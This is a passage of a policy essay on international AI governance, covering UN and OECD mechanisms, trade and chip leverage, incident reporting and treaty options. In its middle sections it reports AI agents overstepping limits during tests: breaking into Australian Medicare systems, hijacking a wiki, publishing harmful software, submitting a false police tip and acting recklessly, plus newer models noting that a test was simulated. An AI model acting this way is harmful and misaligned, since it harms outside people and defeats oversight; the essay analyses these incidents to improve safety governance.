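The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The panel's 40 experts summarise research without telling governments what to do, much as the ozone treaty's scientific panel does, but their work is not tied to a treaty. The United States opposed the appointments. The General Assembly scheduled the dialogue for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The dialogue includes nearly every country but covers only non-military AI and cannot adopt binding rules.

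The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, agreed on a voluntary code for developers of advanced AI in 2023. In February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental research body, opened a reporting framework for it. Companies answer the same questions about topics like risk assessment and security, but nobody checks whether the answers are true. The OECD published the first 20 sets of answers that April.

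In *Making the Paris Process More Effective*, Sabel and Victor (2016) identified a similar weakness in countries' climate pledges, calling them a "grab bag of promises and visions". They wanted volunteer governments to submit their own policies for review outside the UN, whose decisions need consensus. Governments with frontier AI laws could do this now. For instance, the EU and South Korea could examine each other's handling of one serious incident and publish what they learned.

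#### ISO standards

ISO, the global standards body, has members in most countries and a procedure for revising its texts. But few organisations use its AI standards, with the exception of the management standard ISO/IEC 42001, according to interviews by Roberts and Ziosi. Governments and industry groups publish similar guidance, so companies often see no need for another document. In some industries a few large buyers can demand a certificate from their suppliers, but AI developers sell to so many sectors that no group of buyers has that power.

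ISO standards can become binding when a law refers to them. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules encourage countries to base technical regulations on international standards, but allow broad exceptions when a standard would not achieve a legitimate aim. Europe refused to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged, which shows how easily a government can decide that a standard is inadequate.

#### Washington and Beijing

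Agreement between the United States and China would matter most. After their leaders met in September 2026, Washington announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios. When Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. The US treasury secretary said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks included that promise, Voice of America reported.

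The incident channel could be the most useful result. If each side told the other about an AI agent that had escaped a test, officials on both sides would begin to learn what the other considers serious. The two sides would still have no outside reviewer, and neither could show a third country that the other was keeping its word.

### What would make a reluctant country join?

As a penalty default for AI, governments could threaten to withhold market access, chips, public contracts or protection from lawsuits.

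#### Market access

The EU is best placed to use market access as leverage. The AI Act already lets the Commission restrict a general-purpose model or remove it from the European market. Lawmakers could go further and admit only models from countries that have joined an agreement on testing, much as the ozone treaty restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries outside it.

Suppose a developer earns $4 billion a year in Europe and would have to spend $200 million on outside testing to keep selling there. It would pay for the tests. But if the tests delayed a release by three months, and a rival that skipped them took $6 billion of its business elsewhere, the developer would do better to leave Europe. The threat of losing market access therefore works best if the governments of several large markets make it together.

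European hospitals and companies would also lose access to the excluded models, and Washington could retaliate with tariffs. Models with open weights would be harder to block than CFCs because people can download them from anywhere, while CFCs have to pass through a port.

Trade law is a smaller obstacle than it first appears. In 1991 an international trade panel ruled against American restrictions on tuna from fleets that killed dolphins, but a 1998 ruling in effect reversed that decision. According to de Búrca and colleagues, a 2012 decision confirmed that such environmental restrictions are lawful if they follow standards from a competent international body open to all. An ISO standard might therefore help defend a restriction on untested AI models. But those rulings concerned goods, and many people use AI as an online service. The WTO's appeals body has also had too few judges to hear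 cases since 2019, so the losing side can appeal and leave a dispute unresolved.

#### Chips

The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control most of the supply chain for advanced AI chips. Together they could refuse to supply any country whose developers did not follow a testing rule. Such a threat might work on countries that want large data centres but have no chip industry of their own.

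Using access to chips as leverage would work less well on China. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022 to preserve its own lead, so Chinese officials have little reason to believe that accepting a safety rule would restore supply. The restrictions also encourage China to build its own chip industry, which weakens any later threat to withhold chips. To turn the restrictions into a penalty default, Washington would have to promise to relax them in return for verified testing, and many in Congress would object.

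#### Liability

Legislatures could make developers pay for all the harm their models cause, even if they weren't careless, and limit that liability for those that passed an agreed test. Most companies would find the test cheaper than uncertain liability. A country could adopt this law alone, and its courts could enforce it against any developer with assets there.

The EU has moved partly in this direction. Its new product-liability rules cover software and apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, but the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. Victims who sue must be able to trace the harm to a particular model, which may be impossible after a cyberattack. A catastrophe could also cost far more than the company is worth, so the threat of a lawsuit deters companies least from causing the worst outcomes.

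#### Procurement

Governments could buy AI only from developers that submit to common tests. This would be harder to call unfair market interference than a ban, since the state is choosing its own supplier. Public purchasing helped spread forest certification. But government contracts provide only part of a large developer's income, and defence ministries, which might spend the most, are the least likely to give up a more capable model because it lacks a certificate.

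#### Who would threaten the United States?

In the 1980s the United States was both pressing for an ozone treaty and able to punish countries that stayed outside it. It had a huge market, and a 1977 law required its environment agency to regulate substances that could reasonably be expected to damage the ozone layer, so foreign governments could believe that it would act alone.

Today the United States has the leading AI developers, and its federal government is trying to limit even its own states' AI rules. The EU can pressure American companies but has much less influence over the US government, and no one has an obvious way to threaten both the United States and China.

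De Búrca and colleagues observe that new information can alarm the public and leave governments and companies open to penalties they had seemed safe from. For AI, this could happen in Congress. A federal law on frontier models that also covered foreign models sold in the United States would give other countries a reason to negotiate common tests to keep access to the American market.

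## Can dangerous AI be governed by trial and error?

Trial and error is a sensible way to make rules when a failed trial stays in one place, somebody notices it, and people can undo the damage. Most of the European experiments met these conditions. If Denmark's nitrite limit had been too low, the victims would mostly have been Danes, doctors would probably have recognised botulism, and the government could have raised the limit within weeks.

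Frontier AI can fail all three conditions, and it changes faster than governments usually learn. This is the most serious objection to building AI rules from national experiments. It is a good reason to stop countries from experimenting with leaving dangerous models uncontained, but a weaker reason to stop them from trying different containment methods.

### Failures that cross borders

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages. The internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models, and it took both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or personal information. According to Bot Mutiny's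 *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the agent got into four Australian government systems in all.

The Australians had no say in how an American company ran its tests. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents also hijacked a German wiki. During a test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed. In each case the risk fell on people outside the company, and often outside the country whose rules applied.

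Released models spread even more easily, which exposes a lax country's neighbours and undermines comparisons between national rules. An AI-assisted fraud in a country that requires outside testing might involve an untested model from one that does not, so we would learn little about either rule by counting frauds in each country.

### Failures that nobody notices

OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and test runs. On 10 September it emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Staff read the email the next afternoon and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

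OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and a senior executive appeared before Australian lawmakers on 6 October. The government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

The Philadelphia police also learned late about a false tip that an AI had submitted on a real unsolved murder. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted it on 18 July while generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police knew nothing until Anthropic told them on 7 October. They then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam. No detective had wasted time on it, but the police pointed out that unsolved cases involve grieving families. Anthropic judged the real-world impact of this group of cases minimal in *Investigating unintended model actions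 in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).

| Incident in 2026 | Who was affected | Who found it | Time until those affected knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| January: early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Outside organisations | Anthropic, in August | More than six months |
| 18 June: OpenAI agent | Services Australia | OpenAI, by 12 August | 84 days |
| July: OpenAI models | Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models | Hugging Face itself | It detected the intrusion |
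| 18 July: Claude Haiku 4.5 | Philadelphia police | Anthropic | 81 days |

Hugging Face, the exception, announced the break-in before anyone had named OpenAI as the source, according to The Nightly's *How AI model went rogue and attacked a digital library*. A technology company watches its systems closely, but a police tip site or a statistics office may not.

Uneven detection would mislead governments that compared incident counts. Suppose one country has ten incidents and finds eight of them, while another has twenty and finds four. The second country would look twice as safe despite having twice as many incidents. To compare the two, governments would need to know how hard each had searched.

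### A few companies supply the evidence

Twenty-seven countries can each learn something different from applying a river pollution rule, but nearly all the evidence on frontier AI comes from the same few companies, however many governments study them. These companies' testing arrangements also overlap. The OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor, lists models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that reached outside systems during tests managed by the same Israeli start-up. The three apparently separate failures had the same cause, a badly configured test environment.

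The companies also control what others can learn. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Its central estimate, reported in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to three times. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That concern is legitimate, but the redactions leave other governments with little means of checking METR's conclusions.

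### Damage that cannot be undone

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that waiting has extra value when a decision is irreversible and better information is coming. Suppose a government can permit a new kind of AI model now or wait a year. If the model is safe, it brings a benefit of 10 a year, but there is a one-in-five chance that it is dangerous and causes a loss of 30 a year. After the first year the government will know which is true, either from experience or from tests in isolation.

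| Choice | Expected result over two years |
|---|---|
| Permit now, and withdraw the model if it proves dangerous | 10 |
| Test in isolation for a year, then permit it only if it is safe | 8 |
| Permit now, with no way to withdraw it | 4 |

Trying the model at once is better if the government can withdraw it, but if the model's weights are already on the internet, nobody can recall them, and the government should have waited. This result depends on the isolated tests working, because if they reveal nothing, waiting only postpones the same gamble. Four of Anthropic's incidents are relevant here because Anthropic acknowledged that its checks before release had not warned it of misbehaviour this severe.

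Catastrophes are also too rare to be a good basis for comparing rules. Suppose one country's rule leaves a 2 per cent chance of disaster each year and another's leaves 1 per cent. Their chances of getting through ten years without a disaster are 82 and 90 per cent, so ten quiet years in both would provide almost no evidence about which rule is safer. Waiting for a disaster would provide better evidence, but nobody could rerun the same events under the other rule.

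### Ten doublings in three years

METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled human would need. According to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models can now manage tasks of up to 27 hours. If the doubling continued at this pace, tasks would become about a thousand times longer during a three-year policy trial. A rule tested on models that can do a few days' work would then apply to models that could do about 14 years' work.

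Three years is also short by European standards. The EU took three and a half years to get from the Dutch net neutrality law to a regulation, twelve years from the Danish emissions trading scheme to a single cap, and at least 24 years on nitrites.

The pace might not hold, so it is worth trying the slower rates that METR (2026) estimated in January.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in task length over three years |
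|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | 3.6 months | About 1,000 times |
| January 2026, models since 2023 | 131 days | About 330 times |
| January 2026, whole record | 196 days | About 48 times |

The figure of a thousand could be wrong for several reasons. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

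Measurements of long tasks are also rough. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that errors in estimating how long tasks take humans could move a model's task length by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, although the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis.

Real work is harder for AI models than METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on METR's trend with companies' internal measurements. At an 80 per cent success rate, the forecast task lengths were 33 times what OpenAI measured and 41 times what Google measured. Models also lag on tasks that need judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

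Forecasters have also underestimated AI progress. In January, Cotra guessed that the best models would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March she thought this was much too low, because a new model had already reached about 12 (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

Task length doesn't measure danger either. A model that can work alone for a month might be harmless, while one that answers a single question could help someone make a weapon. But the objection doesn't depend on the thousandfold figure, because even the slowest estimate implies that models will change greatly before governments finish comparing their rules. A trial of a particular safety test could be out of date by the time its results arrive, but a trial of reporting deadlines would stay useful for longer, since a deadline doesn't depend on what a model can do.

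### What nuclear power and aviation learned from near misses

Some industries where a disaster would be unacceptable learn from near misses. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators mistakenly cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was at low power and survived. Eighteen months later, operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, who had not been warned about the earlier mistake, repeated it after a similar valve stuck, and part of the core melted.

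American operators set up an institute that year to share reports of such events and send experienced staff from one plant to inspect another. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, operators created a worldwide association that does the same. This is close to what Sabel and Zeitlin mean by dynamic accountability, because a plant's managers have to explain themselves to people who run similar reactors.

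Aviation had a similar failure in December 1974, when an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after misunderstanding the same instructions. That airline had warned its own pilots but had no way to warn other airlines' pilots. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports for the aviation regulator. The regulator normally does not penalize pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days.

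The incidents of 2026 were near misses of this kind. AI developers can replay an incident, which gives them an advantage over reactor operators. Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 case in a simulation. That model took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. The newer models always stated first that the situation was simulated, so Anthropic was cautious about predicting how they would behave in a real one.

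The comparison with nuclear power is weaker in other ways. Nuclear operators have good reason to police each other because they know that one accident can close everyone's plants. Germany, for example, shut eight reactors in 2011 after the Fukushima disaster in Japan. AI developers compete for the same customers, and Anthropic's redactions show how much they want to keep from rivals. Engineers can also tell how close a reactor came to melting because they understand the sequence of failures that leads to a meltdown, whereas there is no agreed sequence for losing control of an AI system.

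Learning from near misses can also be too slow. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, regulators let the others keep flying. They grounded the aircraft worldwide only after a second one crashed less than five months later, bringing the death toll to 346.

Peer review in both industries also depends on compulsory licences. An airline may not test whether certification is necessary by carrying passengers in an uncertified aircraft.

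### Limits that depend on capability

Governments could help rules keep up with AI progress by tying duties to what a model can do instead of to a date. For example, a developer might be allowed to test a modest model on the open internet, but have to use an isolated system and an outside observer once the model could break into well-defended networks. The requirements would then tighten as models improved, without new legislation.

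Trial and error works only if officials can tell when a model crosses a legal threshold. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could handle tasks of about 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours, according to Cotra. Officials could not have told from that estimate whether the model was above or below a 40-hour threshold. The safer choice is to apply the stricter duties whenever the top of the range passes the threshold. This would burden some companies whose models are harmless, but it would also give companies a reason to pay for better measurement.

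### Reports within days

Faster reporting is the easiest improvement, though a deadline alone would have done little for Australia. Of the 84 days before OpenAI emailed Services Australia, up to 55 passed before OpenAI's security team recorded the breach. OpenAI then waited another 29 days. With a 15-day deadline starting when the team recorded the breach, the email would still have taken 70 days. A useful rule would also require developers to search their test records promptly, which Anthropic's experience shows is hard. Its first scan, of about 141,000 records, missed the January incident, and it later widened the search to some 481 million.

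A report also has to reach the right people. Under the EU's rules, reports go to the AI Office in Brussels, which would not help a health agency in Canberra. In September 2026 the Commission confirmed that it had received OpenAI's report on the German wiki but would not say when it arrived.

Early reports can be wrong, too. In July Anthropic described its first three incidents as closer to operational failures. By September it had concluded that its models had also misread evidence in their own favour and acted recklessly. Governments that relied on the first report alone would have fixed the test environments but overlooked the models' behaviour. They should therefore require a second report once the company has finished investigating.

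Nuclear law suggests that states can quickly agree on rules for reporting accidents. The Soviet Union did not warn its neighbours about Chernobyl, and a Swedish power station raised the alarm after detecting radiation. Five months after the explosion, states adopted a convention that requires them to notify countries that a nuclear accident could affect. It took effect a month later. A similar convention for AI could cover escaped agents and stolen models. But it took a disaster to produce the nuclear convention, and a government can't report an incident that a company hasn't disclosed to it.

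### Should a treaty or a pause come first?

Some people conclude that the world should agree on limits before anyone experiments. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in a 2025 book that governments should jointly halt work toward AI more capable than humans. That October, the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and others signed a statement calling for a ban on such AI until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public supports it. Mowshowitz, who thinks very fast progress would most likely end in disaster, notes that governments could stop the laboratories or the laboratories could choose to stop.

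Some developers want a milder version. Anthropic supports a "coordinated, verifiable approach to pacing frontier AI development", in which companies would slow down together and others could check that they had. OpenAI and Anthropic have both called for global defences against AI threats, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026). A company that asks for a joint slowdown while continuing to race has a conflict of interest, though no company can solve the problem by stopping alone.

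If these warnings are right, a pause is the only policy here that removes the danger of a first, irreversible mistake. But it requires inspectors who can find secret training, a test for when to lift it, and an agreement between the United States and China, which is the hardest agreement to get. During the pause, governments would have to learn which safety methods work. One way would be to compare the results of national experiments in isolated laboratories.

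### A binding floor with experiments above it

A more modest treaty could set a *binding floor*, a minimum that no country may go below, and let countries try different rules above it. This resembles the EU's minimum harmonisation, but the floor would come before the experiments, whereas the simplest version of the proposal starts with the experiments.

The 2026 incidents suggest what the floor could include. Anthropic believes its four cybersecurity incidents would not have happened if its test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. The floor could therefore require developers to isolate risky tests and have someone else check the isolation. It could also require them to search their records, and to notify victims and governments within days. It would have to apply to models still in development, which the EU's law may not cover because of its research exclusion.

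Above the minimum standard, one country could license private auditors while another used government inspectors. Both countries could give their auditors the same test environments, with faults planted in them, and compare how many each group found. A failed experiment would mean that an auditor missed a planted fault, a mistake that is local, visible and easy to correct.

If countries may never go below the floor, they cannot easily discover that a requirement is useless. Exemptions that expire each year, like those for methyl bromide, could allow some testing, but only of requirements whose failure would do limited harm. The treaty would also have to protect stricter national laws, or the countries that pioneered them could lose them, as the Netherlands did with its net neutrality law.

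Which countries join matters more than how many. Minimum rules that bound only the United States and China would cover most of the companies whose tests could harm Australia's health agency. The agency would get almost no protection from rules covering fifty countries without frontier developers. The American and Chinese governments are the hardest to bind, but they would have to accept much less than under a pause. Neither gains much from letting its own companies' agents escape, so isolation and prompt warning are probably the easiest duties for them to accept.
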